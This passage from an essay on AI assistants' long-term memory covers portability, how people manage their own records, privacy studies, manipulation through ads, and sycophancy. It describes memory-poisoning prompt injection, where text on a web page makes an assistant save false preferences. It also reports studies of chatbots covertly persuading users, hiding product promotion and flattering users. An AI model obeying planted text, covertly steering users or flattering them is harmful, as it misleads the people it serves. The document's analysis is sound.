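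Zweifel-Keegan considers downloads riskier for individuals than direct transfers, which don't leave the data in a downloads folder or require the user to upload it anywhere. But with a direct transfer, the sending company needs to know whether the recipient is safe. The maker of a free "AI companion" app could persuade people to authorise a transfer of their assistant's entire memory and then sell the data.

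A provider that vets the recipients of memory data itself can use the same checks to protect users and to obstruct competitors. A small company with a better way of handling memory might never get permission to receive users' data. Developers have already struggled to pass such checks under the DMA. MyData's *Interoperability and the DMA in Action* (2024), a report on their experience, warns that the Commission may have to step in if gatekeepers make verification too hard.

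The Data Transfer Initiative's answer is a shared registry of recipients, which was near the end of its pilot in March 2026. It checks whether a company stores data securely, whether it might abuse the data and whether its consent screens accurately describe what it will do. The developer of a new assistant could pass one check and show the result to every provider. That seems much better than leaving the decision to the company the customer is leaving. But the registry isn't wholly independent of such companies, since the initiative's partners include Apple, Google and Meta, so a rejected start-up would want someone outside the initiative to hear its appeal.

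The registry covers only direct transfers, which are still rare for assistants. Someone who pastes a list of memories into an unfamiliar app, or uploads a ZIP file to it, has to judge the company without the registry's help.

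## How people manage the records they hold themselves

Someone who moves a memory to a new assistant, or keeps it on a laptop, is also responsible for maintaining it. The line about stability would have lasted just as long in a file on Ruth's computer if she had never opened the file. User-held memory gives people more control in practice only if they maintain it.

Since the 1980s, when most personal records were on paper, researchers in personal information management have studied how people keep, organise, find and discard their own records. Their findings suggest that people are good at getting back to the records they use but bad at looking after the rest.

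### Finding files and old email

People put a lot of effort into filing, but it doesn't always help them find things later. Steve Whittaker, a psychologist then at IBM, and his colleagues recorded more than 85,000 actions by 345 long-term users of one email program as they looked for old messages. The program offered folders, tags, search and threading, which groups a message with its replies, but people most often scrolled. According to the team's paper, *Am I wasting my time organizing email?* (2011), people who had built complex folders did rely on them, but this was inefficient and made them no more likely to find the message. Lifehacker Australia gives the study's average times as 58 seconds using folders and 17 seconds using search. People chose their own method, so some of that gap may reflect which messages they were looking for.

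People prefer browsing for their files to searching for them. Bergman, Beyth-Marom and colleagues (2008), in *Improved search engines and navigation preference in personal information management*, asked Windows and Mac users how they found their documents. On average, users estimated that they browsed through folders 56–68% of the time and searched only 4–15%. Better search engines barely changed this, and most people searched only when they had forgotten where a file was. In UC Santa Cruz's *Total recall*, Whittaker says people prefer browsing because it takes less thought than searching, which requires them to think of a document's words, type or date.

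Browsing folders works well for files in current use. In *The Effect of Folder Structure on Personal File Navigation* (Bergman, Whittaker and colleagues, 2010), 296 people, mostly students and staff at Sheffield University, looked for 1,131 files on their own computers. They found 94% of them, taking just under 15 seconds on average. The files came from each person's list of recent documents, which made them easier to find. The paper also cites evidence that folders work less well in other ways. In one earlier study, almost 40% of people's email folders contained two items or fewer. When people showed researchers around their files, they usually expressed dissatisfaction and started reorganising during the tour.

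An assistant finds the records itself, so Ruth wouldn't need to be good with folders, but she would need to notice wrong entries. These studies didn't test that skill, because they measured people looking for something they wanted, and people don't look for an entry they don't know exists.

### Why people keep too much

For *The Long Term Fate of Our Digital Belongings* (2007), Marshall, Bly and Brun-Cottan interviewed 12 experienced computer users at home, mostly at their own computers. Most came from households that had already lost something valuable, such as photographs or unfinished writing. The participants knew about backups but seldom made them consistently. One woman said she liked to keep things in two places, but she couldn't produce a disc to copy to and didn't know how to make the copy. One man had almost 13,000 emails that he had never backed up.

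Marshall (2008), in *Rethinking Personal Digital Archiving, Part 1*, calls people's habit of leaving their records unattended "benign neglect". This works for a shoebox of printed photos, which will probably still be there in 20 years, but badly for digital files, because computers fail and people forget what they have and where they put it. Marshall argues that people neglect their records because they lack the time and patience to look after them and can't predict which ones they will care about later.

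That last difficulty also explains much of the clutter. Deleting something requires a decision that the owner might regret, while keeping it has no visible downside, so the clutter grows. The people Marshall and her colleagues interviewed found it much easier to say that their email mattered as a whole than to judge each of 10,000 messages. Fisher, Brush and colleagues (2006), in *Revisiting Whittaker & Sidner's "Email Overload" Ten Years Later*, examined 600 mailboxes at a technology company and found archives ten times as large as in 1996, although inboxes were about the same size.

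Filing also requires people to predict where they will later look for something. Ruth could put a letter about her father's care under family, health or money. A year later she would have to remember which she had chosen, and on another day she might have chosen differently.

Ofer Bergman and Whittaker brought much of this research together in a 2016 book, *The Science of Managing Our Digital Stuff*, which describes three steps: choosing what to keep, organising it and retrieving it. A 2018 review of the same title in *American Archivist* highlights the finding that people seldom decide to dispose of digital data, and often decide irrationally when they do. The reviewer complains that most of the studies date from before 2010. Bergman and Whittaker had anticipated this objection, writing that the problems "are depressingly familiar, even though the technologies are different". They are probably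 right about deletion, since cheaper storage has weakened the reasons to delete, but their evidence on search is more dated.

Keeping too much does more harm in an assistant's memory than on a disk. An old file sits unused in its folder, but an old memory can enter the assistant's context and change an answer. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, describes running a pretend stock portfolio with an assistant. Almost six months later, Grush asked about real investments, and the assistant reported how much one of the pretend holdings had gained.

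Losing an assistant's memory is usually less serious than losing photographs. Ruth could describe her job and diet again in a few minutes. The bigger danger with an assistant is often the information that stays in its memory, whereas Marshall worried mostly about what people would lose.

### Personal data stores

Several projects have offered people a single place to keep their data and control who uses it. The best known is Solid, which Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, started at MIT. Users keep their data in online stores called pods, choose who hosts the pods and decide which applications can read or change the data. In 2018 Berners-Lee co-founded the company Inrupt to build a business around Solid. The government of Flanders, in Belgium, has backed pods for residents' official records, but Solid hasn't caught on with the general public. No large social network or email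 service keeps its users' data this way.

Services for storing medical records had similar trouble. Google Health, which opened in 2008, let people gather their records in one account. Google closed it at the start of 2012, saying it hadn't found a way to turn limited use into widespread adoption. Microsoft's HealthVault lasted from 2007 to 2019.

An empty personal data store is useless to its owner, and developers have little reason to support a store that few people have. Companies that profit from holding data have even less reason to move it elsewhere. Users also have to choose a host and approve permissions now, while much of the benefit is avoiding a harm that may never happen.

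A memory store for assistants avoids one of these problems because it fills automatically. OpenClaw's users don't have to type in their preferences before the software becomes useful. That makes adoption more likely than it was for Solid, at least among people who already want an assistant. But it also means the store's owner didn't write most of its contents and may not have read them.

### What ChatGPT wrote about 65 people

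The best evidence on what an assistant saves comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, the study that found the "User likes Nirvana" record. Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The participants used their legal right of access to get their histories from OpenAI, then donated them to the study. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of the participants.

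The researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" or "forget" to see who had initiated each memory. They found a request in 84 cases, or 4%, so ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detected request. A keyword search could miss a request like "from now on, call me Ruth", but it would have to miss a great many to change the overall result. Only 25 people had made a detectable request.

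The researchers classed 28% of the memories as personal data under the GDPR. They put 7% in the categories that the law specially protects, most often health. OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive information unless the user asked. In a shorter version of the study, Dash and colleagues reported finding at least one specially protected memory for 35 of the 65 people.

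The 28% is a rough figure because a language model, GPT-4o, did the labelling. When two of the researchers checked 100 memories by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only about 74%. A lawyer might put the figure much higher, because the GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data.

GPT-4o also labeled 52% of the memories as containing psychological information. One recorded that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". That is close to what happened to Ruth, but it isn't typical, since nearly three quarters of the psychological memories recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary goals and preferences. Emotions appeared in 153 memories, about 7% of the total. The psychological labels were more reliable, and the researchers agreed with the model on 93% of them.

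The researchers measured how well memories were grounded in what users had said by checking for shared words. On average, 84% of a memory's words also appeared somewhere in the user's history, which included earlier memories. The figure fell to 47% when they compared each memory only with the message that triggered it. Neither figure measures accuracy, and Ruth's line would have scored well on the first because she did type "cope" and "uncertainty".

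In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o classified 77% of the memories as things users had said, directly or in other words, and another 14% as following logically from what they had said. It classified the remaining 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, though some of those came from uploaded files it had no access to. ChatGPT's memories were therefore fairly faithful to what users had said, but a person with 30 memories could expect two or three doubtful ones.

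Paid research participants may not be typical users. Of the 80 participants, 58 were men and about two thirds were under 35. The data also predates OpenAI's move from ChatGPT's old list of saved memories to a system that relies even less on users asking it to remember things.

The study examined the memories ChatGPT wrote but doesn't show whether anyone read them. Still, the 2,050 memories among 65 people average about 32 each, which would take a few minutes to check, far less time than 13,000 emails. If people don't check their memories, the amount of reading is probably not the main reason.

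### What users know about their assistant's memory

Many people don't know there is anything to check. Of the seven assistants with long-term memory that Jarin and colleagues list, only Mistral's has it off by default, and people who never chose a feature have little reason to look for its settings.

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, mostly young and highly educated. Some thought an assistant's memory vanished when a conversation ended, while others thought it became part of the model's training. One participant had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it, and even an AI researcher in the group hadn't used the feature.

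In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), ten computer science students used a copy of ChatGPT for tasks that contained personal details. They didn't know the study was about privacy. None of them looked for the memory setting until a panel beside the conversation gave them a shortcut to it.

People who want an assistant to forget something have trouble too. In their work on what AI should forget, Xu and colleagues gave 15 people a conversation to have with an assistant and asked them to assume they didn't want it to keep what they had told it. All 15 had wanted this in real life at some point. Only three found the memory settings. Seven told the assistant to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation. The app was unfamiliar, so they might have done better with their own assistant.

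Grush says that telling ChatGPT to forget something works, but people can't tell whether it has worked. One participant in the study by Xu and colleagues complained that there was "no notification" even after deleting something twice. Such doubt is reasonable, because *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) shows that deleting a single message can leave the information in the assistant's other replies. If Ruth deleted her message about the scan, the assistant's explanation of the hospital letter would still reveal it.

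People still value being able to delete their records. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), a study of chatbots as emotional support, 116 participants (about a third) said that privacy controls let them disclose more deeply and honestly. They mentioned deletion more than any other control. This is a good reason to offer deletion and a stronger reason to make sure it works, because people will say more if they believe they can delete it later. The study also suggests a problem for local memory, since participants associated on-device processing with a less capable assistant.

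These studies are small or artificial, and none measured how often people review or delete memories in everyday use, though providers could easily count this.

### Bad habits or bad tools

The people Marshall and her colleagues interviewed had used computers for at least seven years and believed in making backups, but they still didn't make them. People who don't back up their photographs are unlikely to back up a memory file either, so many owners of a local memory will eventually lose it unless backups are automatic.

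The case for blaming the tools is stronger for errors. Whittaker's email users did well with search and threading, which required no filing in advance. The students used privacy controls once the controls were in front of them. Information Today describes a survey of 110 writers in which most admitted to benign neglect of their records, but 80% said they would welcome instruction in preserving them. They might not have followed that instruction, but they evidently weren't indifferent.

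Neglect is a problem for provider-held memory too. Ruth left the line about stability on her provider's page for nine months. Providers' users are no more careful than people who hold their own records, but providers have staff and software to maintain what they store. Software on a user's own device could do much of that maintenance.

Supporters of user-held memory should worry more that a memory can go wrong without anyone noticing. People notice a missing file because it stops their work, but even a careful record keeper would have had no particular reason to question the job advice Ruth got in June. A good design therefore has to work for people who don't check their records, or else point out the doubtful entry to them.

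### Remedies that need little effort

Expiry dates require the least from users. If memories about moods and current problems expired after 30 days, the line about stability would have been deleted by the end of March. Ruth's penicillin allergy should never expire, so the software would have to distinguish temporary facts from lasting ones, and it had already wrongly recorded her remark as a lasting trait. A safer rule would be to keep what the user asked the system to remember and let anything it inferred expire unless the user confirmed it. Deleting only unused memories wouldn't have helped Ruth, because a profile that loads with every conversation is always in use.

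FENCE, a prototype by Xu and colleagues, screens conversations before they enter the memory. Users choose once which of the researchers' 15 categories to protect, and all of them start switched on. A model then labels each message, and a conversation in a protected category stays out of the memory. By default the conversation itself disappears after 24 hours, though the user can extend this to a week or keep it. One of the categories is emotionally vulnerable disclosure, so FENCE would probably have kept Ruth's remark out of the memory.

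In the test with 15 people, 12 found it easier to understand what would be remembered with FENCE than with ordinary controls, and 10 rated FENCE as more usable. It didn't clearly reduce their mental effort. The researchers were testing their own design, and the sessions lasted only about an hour, so they couldn't see whether people would keep it switched on for a year.

The filter also makes mistakes. On 1,300 test messages, Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run at home, caught about 82% of the content researchers had labelled as sensitive, while Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 94%. With either model, about a third of the items flagged were false alarms. A fully local assistant would have to use the weaker filter, because the stronger one would require sending messages to Google.

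Because FENCE excludes whole conversations, it can also lose information people want to keep. One participant pointed out that a chat might contain months of unrelated material, and that a fictional character's trauma could trigger the filter. If Ruth had mentioned her allergy while discussing the scan, the assistant wouldn't have remembered it.

Grush recommends memory-free modes for casual questions and experiments. These modes are less help to some of the people Xu and colleagues surveyed, who said more than they intended while distressed, drunk or short of sleep. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting each conversation without memory and letting the user switch on a particular part of it, such as work or family. If Ruth had kept her health separate from her work, her bad night in February wouldn't have affected the job advice in June. Some assistants keep nothing after a session ends.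 Tech and Social Cohesion gives the example of the YPS AI Agent, built for young peacebuilders.

Another approach is to help users reveal less. Dash and colleagues built a tool that suggests less personal wording before the user sends a message, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about how to quit. This works for requests for information, but it would not have suited Ruth, who needed help with her own letter.

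Prompts to review memories can easily become a nuisance. Zhang and colleagues propose that each new memory wait for the user's approval, but in the conversations that Dash and colleagues studied, ChatGPT saved a memory about once every 11 user messages. People who had to approve memories that often would soon stop reading them. It would be better to ask when a memory is about to affect an answer. In June, the assistant could have asked Ruth whether she still preferred stability before using that preference to compare the offers. She would have had only one question to answer and a reason to care about it.

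Assistants can also tidy the store themselves, as ChatGPT does with dreaming and OpenClaw does with its background process. This is the best remedy for people who will never review their records, and there may be many of them. But it takes away some of the control that user-held memory was supposed to give them. When software merges or drops entries, it affects what the assistant will assume about its user. It might make a guess look like a fact just by leaving out the date. If the model that does the tidying runs on a provider's servers, the provider may also receive the whole store, including notes that no request would have retrieved.

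Users would keep more control if the software archived old entries instead of deleting them, preserved the original wording and let people reverse any change. But most people won't open a history of changes like Gemini's. For them, the software's rules for tidying entries will largely determine what the memory contains, and the assistant's maker will usually write those rules, even when the files are on the user's own laptop.

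## Whether the holder of memory can manipulate the user

A provider that uses its stored memory of a person to answer their questions could also use that memory against them. Suppose Ruth's provider earned a commission on income insurance. With the line about stability in the context, the provider could answer her question about the two jobs by dwelling on what happens when a contract ends and then recommending a policy. Even if every sentence were true, the answer would be manipulative because it would exploit her fear and hide the commission.

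### Knowledge, a motive and a channel

To manipulate Ruth, the provider would need knowledge of her, a motive to influence her and a way to do it, which here is the assistant's answer. Each arrangement for holding memory leaves some of these conditions in place.

| Arrangement | Knowledge of the user | Motive to influence | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-held memory | Provider has the whole record | Unchanged | Provider's model writes the answer |
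| Portable memory | Every provider the user chooses gets a copy or access | Unchanged, though users can leave more easily | Current provider's model writes the answer |
| Local memory, remote model | Provider gets what each request contains | Unchanged | Provider's model writes the answer |
| Local memory, local model | Provider gets nothing | The model's maker could train one in | A model on the user's device writes the answer |

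Storing memory on the user's device protects the user less than it seems to if the model runs on the provider's servers. When the user is making a decision, good retrieval software sends the provider the notes that matter most to it, and the provider's model then writes the advice.

If users hold the memory, the provider has no central collection of records. It can't search millions of them for people who fear uncertainty, or wait for one of those people to have a bad week. This is a gain for users because choosing whom to approach and when is a large part of advertising.

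Running the model at home as well removes nearly all of the remaining risk of manipulation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a home computer. It normally shifted people's political opinions by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. When a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, the shift rose to about 9 points, at least as much as a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved. So a downloaded model could be both persuasive and designed to promote a particular cause, but its maker wouldn't know who was using it and couldn't send it a new list of sponsors each month.

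### Whether knowing a person helps to persuade them

Who holds the memory matters mainly if personal knowledge makes persuasion more effective, and early results suggested that it makes it much more effective. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found in four studies with 1,788 people that messages ChatGPT had matched to a reader's psychological profile were more influential than messages it had not matched.

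In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 people to debate social and political questions for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these facts than when it was a person without them.

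Because of a calculation error, the paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal facts than without them, which is the comparison that matters for memory. The *Author Correction* (2026) estimates that the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase, so they may have helped GPT-4 a lot or not at all.

A much larger experiment found that personalisation made models slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The personalised versions used the person's starting opinion and their explanation of it, and some also used nine facts such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. Telling a model to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.34 points, and telling it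 to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.60.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), which used a task closer to Ruth's. In the study, 240 people ranked three drug-company stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and ranked them again. For half the participants, the AI framed its arguments to suit their circumstances and values, without changing the recommendation or the evidence. Of these participants, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and their odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking were roughly double (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38 times). They felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. Matching the AI's style to participants' personalities made no reliable difference to their choices.

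Tailoring can also make an assistant less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, gave 407 people an invented plan for a flood barrier and a budget that experts recommended. An assistant then argued against the experts. It was most persuasive when its tone was neutral and it did not refer to the person's background. Tailoring or a warm tone alone weakened the effect, but the two together restored it. Most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, whichever version of the assistant they talked to.

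### Why the experiments disagree

The kind of personal data used explains part of the difference. It is hard to work out how to persuade someone from their age and gender, but their values bear directly on how much risk to take with their savings. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) defended an earlier experiment in which demographic tailoring hadn't helped, but agreed it didn't show that personalisation fails. They had expected their result to be closer to the minimum effect of personalisation than the maximum. Richer data can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hackenburg's larger experiment included people's own reasons for their opinions and these barely helped.

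How easily memory can sway a user probably also depends on the decision. Rahman and colleagues chose stocks that were about equally good, so a small influence could change their ranking. Ruth's job offers were also similar, and the right choice depended on how much she disliked risk, which the assistant's memory of her supposedly recorded.

How the assistant uses the data may matter too. A skilled manipulator would use it less obviously than the assistant in the flood-barrier study, which announced that it would explain things in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies, and then built analogies from them. An analogy between flood sensors and a person's guitar practice could easily distract from the argument.

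Tailoring also has to fit the person. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that charity appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, while correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one. A mistaken memory might therefore protect the user a little. If Ruth is comfortable with risk but her memory records her as nervous, an insurance pitch based on that memory may not persuade her. Correcting it would get her better advice, but would also help a manipulator target her.

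Results can also depend on the comparison group. The 81.2% figure comes from comparing a personalised AI with human debaters, so it includes whatever advantage GPT-4 had without the personal facts. Yazan and colleagues describe a similar problem in a series of political experiments by other researchers. Personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in three experiments that had no unpersonalised version for comparison. A fourth included one and found no significant difference between the two.

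Studies also differ in whether they measure attitudes or behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the effects on people's attitudes didn't predict the effects on their behaviour, so a small change in opinion doesn't prove that AI has little effect on what people do.

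The biggest gap in the evidence is that the experiments were short. Most involved a single conversation, and even the five-day trial in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) covered much less than a year of confiding in an assistant. Nobody has tested an assistant that knows as much about its user as Ruth's did and is trying to sell that user something. The researchers also fixed the topic and timing in advance, whereas a company with a long record of a user could choose both.

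### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The best evidence on longer contact is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They asked those who already used AI to bring a handoff document written by their usual assistant, much as people do when moving a memory between assistants. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation.

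Attitudes toward basic income moved by only 0.034 standard deviations in the group targeted by the hidden campaign, compared with 0.36 in another group that had a single open conversation on the subject. The hidden campaign had few chances to raise basic income. Only about 3.4% of the targeted group's conversations touched on it, and 40% of the people never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to bring up economic topics. People whose earlier conversations had offered more chances to raise the subject heard more of the arguments but were no more persuaded.

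People in every group could bring a handoff document, so Velez and colleagues weren't testing the effect of those documents. Their result still counts against the idea that a familiar assistant with some background on a person can easily reshape their politics. However, they deliberately kept the chatbot restrained. A company willing to be blunter might influence users more, at a greater risk of being caught.

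Some people did notice. Compared with people who had used an unmodified chatbot, the group rated its chatbot as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it. This gives some support for portable memory, since a company that steers its users has more to lose if they can take their memory with them when they leave. But the differences were only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the participants knew they were in a study.

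Shopping is different because the user gives the assistant an opportunity to persuade them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose an e-book from a catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of random picks would have been sponsored.

| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias and correctly identified the promoted books (average score) |
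|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbots often tailored their pitch to the shopper, and conversations with more tailoring were more likely to end in the choice of a sponsored book. Sponsored choices were more strongly associated with playing down the other books than with tailoring. The chatbots did this by adding warnings about those books or describing them flatly. Each shopper had only one session, so the chatbots had no earlier conversations to draw on, and keeping memory on the shopper's own device would not have protected anyone.

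An assistant told to promote something may not need clever techniques to manipulate users. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which people moved towards harmful financial and emotional choices when a chatbot had a hidden aim. The hidden aim alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological strategies. The provider's motive therefore seems more dangerous than its knowledge of the user, at least when users ask for a recommendation.

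### What ChatGPT uses to choose advertisements

ChatGPT is the clearest case of an assistant with both memory and advertising. OpenAI began showing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites reports that ad revenue reached an annual rate of about $100 million within six weeks. Google also sells ads in AI Overviews, but those are AI-written summaries in its search results.

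Ads appear only on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, if a user has ad personalisation and memory switched on, the system may choose ads using past chats and stored memories as well as the current conversation. Users can switch off personalisation altogether, or only the use of past chats and memory, but they will still get ads based on what they are discussing. Free users can remove ads entirely if they accept fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. Temporary chats don't carry ads.

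The rules are stricter in the European Union. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that OpenAI's privacy policy there relies on consent for personalised ads, which can use earlier chats. For generic ads, which use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, it relies on legitimate interests. OpenAI didn't offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland at first. In late August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that OpenAI would ask people to opt in before personalised ads began.

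Advertisers don't see anyone's chats or memories. But tests by the news site 404 Media, described in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), found that they can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers and target the ChatGPT users who match. OpenAI told 404 Media that a list needs at least 25,000 matches for this and that advertisers can't see who matched. An insurer could therefore pay to reach its old customers without learning anything about Ruth, while OpenAI's own system handles both her memory and the insurer's money.

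A labelled ad below an answer doesn't hide its aim, so most such ads aren't manipulation. An ad could still exploit a user's weakness if the system chose it because of that weakness. OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, mental health and politics, which should have kept them out of Ruth's February chat. But that rule is about where an ad appears, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether a memory from a health conversation can help choose an ad in a later conversation about jobs. By then, the memory "prefers stability" no longer looks related to health.

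OpenAI also promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that they run on separate systems. The book experiment suggests that this promise matters most. Putting sponsored books first in a chat, with neutral descriptions, led people to choose them little more often than an ordinary search page did. Letting the model argue for them more than doubled the share of people who chose one. If OpenAI keeps its promise, users avoid the worst of the danger, but a company that depends on advertising will always have a reason to let ads influence the answers.

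Portable memory could extend the same problem to other companies. When Google promoted its import tools, *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026), an article in the advertising trade publication MediaPost, predicted a substantial impact for advertisers. The prediction is plausible because an import can quickly give a company that sells ads years of background on a new user.

### Memories that outsiders plant

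Someone without direct access to an assistant's memory might still be able to add to it. Loomba and Leong point out that if what a system stores will influence its later behaviour, attackers have a reason to manipulate it, for instance by embedding an instruction in a document or web page. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that outside material could make ChatGPT save false memories, including that the user was 102 years old.

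A planted memory can also be more serious. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to summarise a software company's web page, and text on the page leads the system to record that she trusts that company's payroll software. Months later she asks which software her firm should buy, and the assistant bases its answer on a preference she never had. The company had its own motive and used the assistant to reach her, so it didn't need to know anything about her. Paying for an ad-free plan wouldn't have helped, and the planted note wouldn't be labelled "Sponsored".

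Every arrangement is exposed to this, but they differ in who could discover the note and remove it.

| Where the memory is | How a planted note gets in | Who could notice it | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the provider | A page, file or email the assistant reads | The provider, from the same text in many accounts; the user, if the settings page displays it | The provider, for everyone at once; the user, for their own entry |
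| Imported from another assistant | With the pasted list or uploaded history | The user, when reviewing the import | The user, in both the old and new copies |
| In a shared store | Through any assistant allowed to write to it | The user, if the store records where each note came from | The user or the store's operator, once for every assistant |
| On the user's device | Anything the local assistant reads | The user, or checking software on the device | The user |

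Provider-held memory makes planted sentences easier to detect and remove. A security team that found the same odd sentence in 10,000 users' memories would know that the users had not each typed it, and could delete it from all of them. When people keep their notes to themselves, anyone who might recognise the pattern can't see it. Ruth could search the files on her own laptop for the software company's name, but she would need a reason to look.

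Imported memories are probably the hardest to judge. A note in a pasted list may no longer show which web page it came from, and the new assistant may treat it as something the old one learned from Ruth. A shared store would spread the note to every assistant she uses, though one correction would also fix it in all of them. Recording the source of each memory would help in all four cases. If the answer about payroll software had included the fact that the preference came from the seller's own website, Ruth would have known how much to trust it.

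### Changing the holder or changing the rules

Labels are the usual remedy for advertising, but they did poorly with books. With a warning and "Sponsored" tags, 55.5% of people chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, telling them that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. The results may differ because this warning was about the chatbot's purpose in the conversation, whereas a tag describes the book. But the book buyers were also warned that the chatbot would promote some titles, and people may be more guarded about politics than about novels.

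A ban on sponsored persuasion inside answers would do more than a label, because it would remove companies' financial motive to slant those answers. The ban would apply wherever the memory was stored. Companies could still sell separate ads, as OpenAI does now, but a stricter version could stop them from using memory to choose those ads without the user's consent.

Design can also limit manipulation. Cross-Border Data Forum's *New Study* summarises a proposal for a "Sealed Mode", which would keep conversations on subjects such as health out of training, advertising and wider access within the company. This would suit Ruth's February conversation, provided that the memory system couldn't turn it into a harmless-looking preference first. Users have at least one defence too. *Just Ask for a Table* found that requesting a table, in about thirty tokens (roughly two dozen words), defeated sponsored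 recommendations in twelve models. A table gives each option the same amount of space, which probably makes it harder to undersell the alternatives.

Rules need someone to enforce them, and companies can break promises. A local model with local memory doesn't depend on either, so it offers the strongest protection against a provider for people who can accept a less capable assistant. For everyone who rents a model, holding the memory themselves mainly prevents the provider from stockpiling their data. That limits targeted advertising but does little about biased answers. Ruth would be in more danger if she kept her notes on her laptop and asked a model whose owner took commissions than if she left them with a company that couldn't sell its answers.

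## Whether memory makes assistants more sycophantic over time

An assistant can mislead a user even when nobody earns a commission. Suppose Ruth argues with her sister about their father's care, then asks the assistant whether she has been unfair. The assistant has months of conversations with Ruth, all giving only her side. It might tell her she has done nothing wrong because that fits the record and is what she hopes to hear.

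Sycophancy like this can happen without the provider wanting to exploit anyone. Companies train models partly on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer agreement, though less than one might expect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded three collections of such choices. In the collection where this tendency was strongest, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%. The preference was often largest where agreement was reasonable.

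*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) separates the features of a sycophantic answer from its effects on the reader. Memory could make an assistant's answers more agreeable. It could also make people feel closer to the assistant or rely on it more, even if its answers stayed as frank as before. Most experiments have tested only one of these possibilities.

### Agreement in the answers

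Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected real conversations from 38 American students, who each sent a chatbot about 90 messages over two weeks, asking their everyday questions. The researchers then gave five models either a student's chat history or a memory profile made from it, and asked them about ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

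| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
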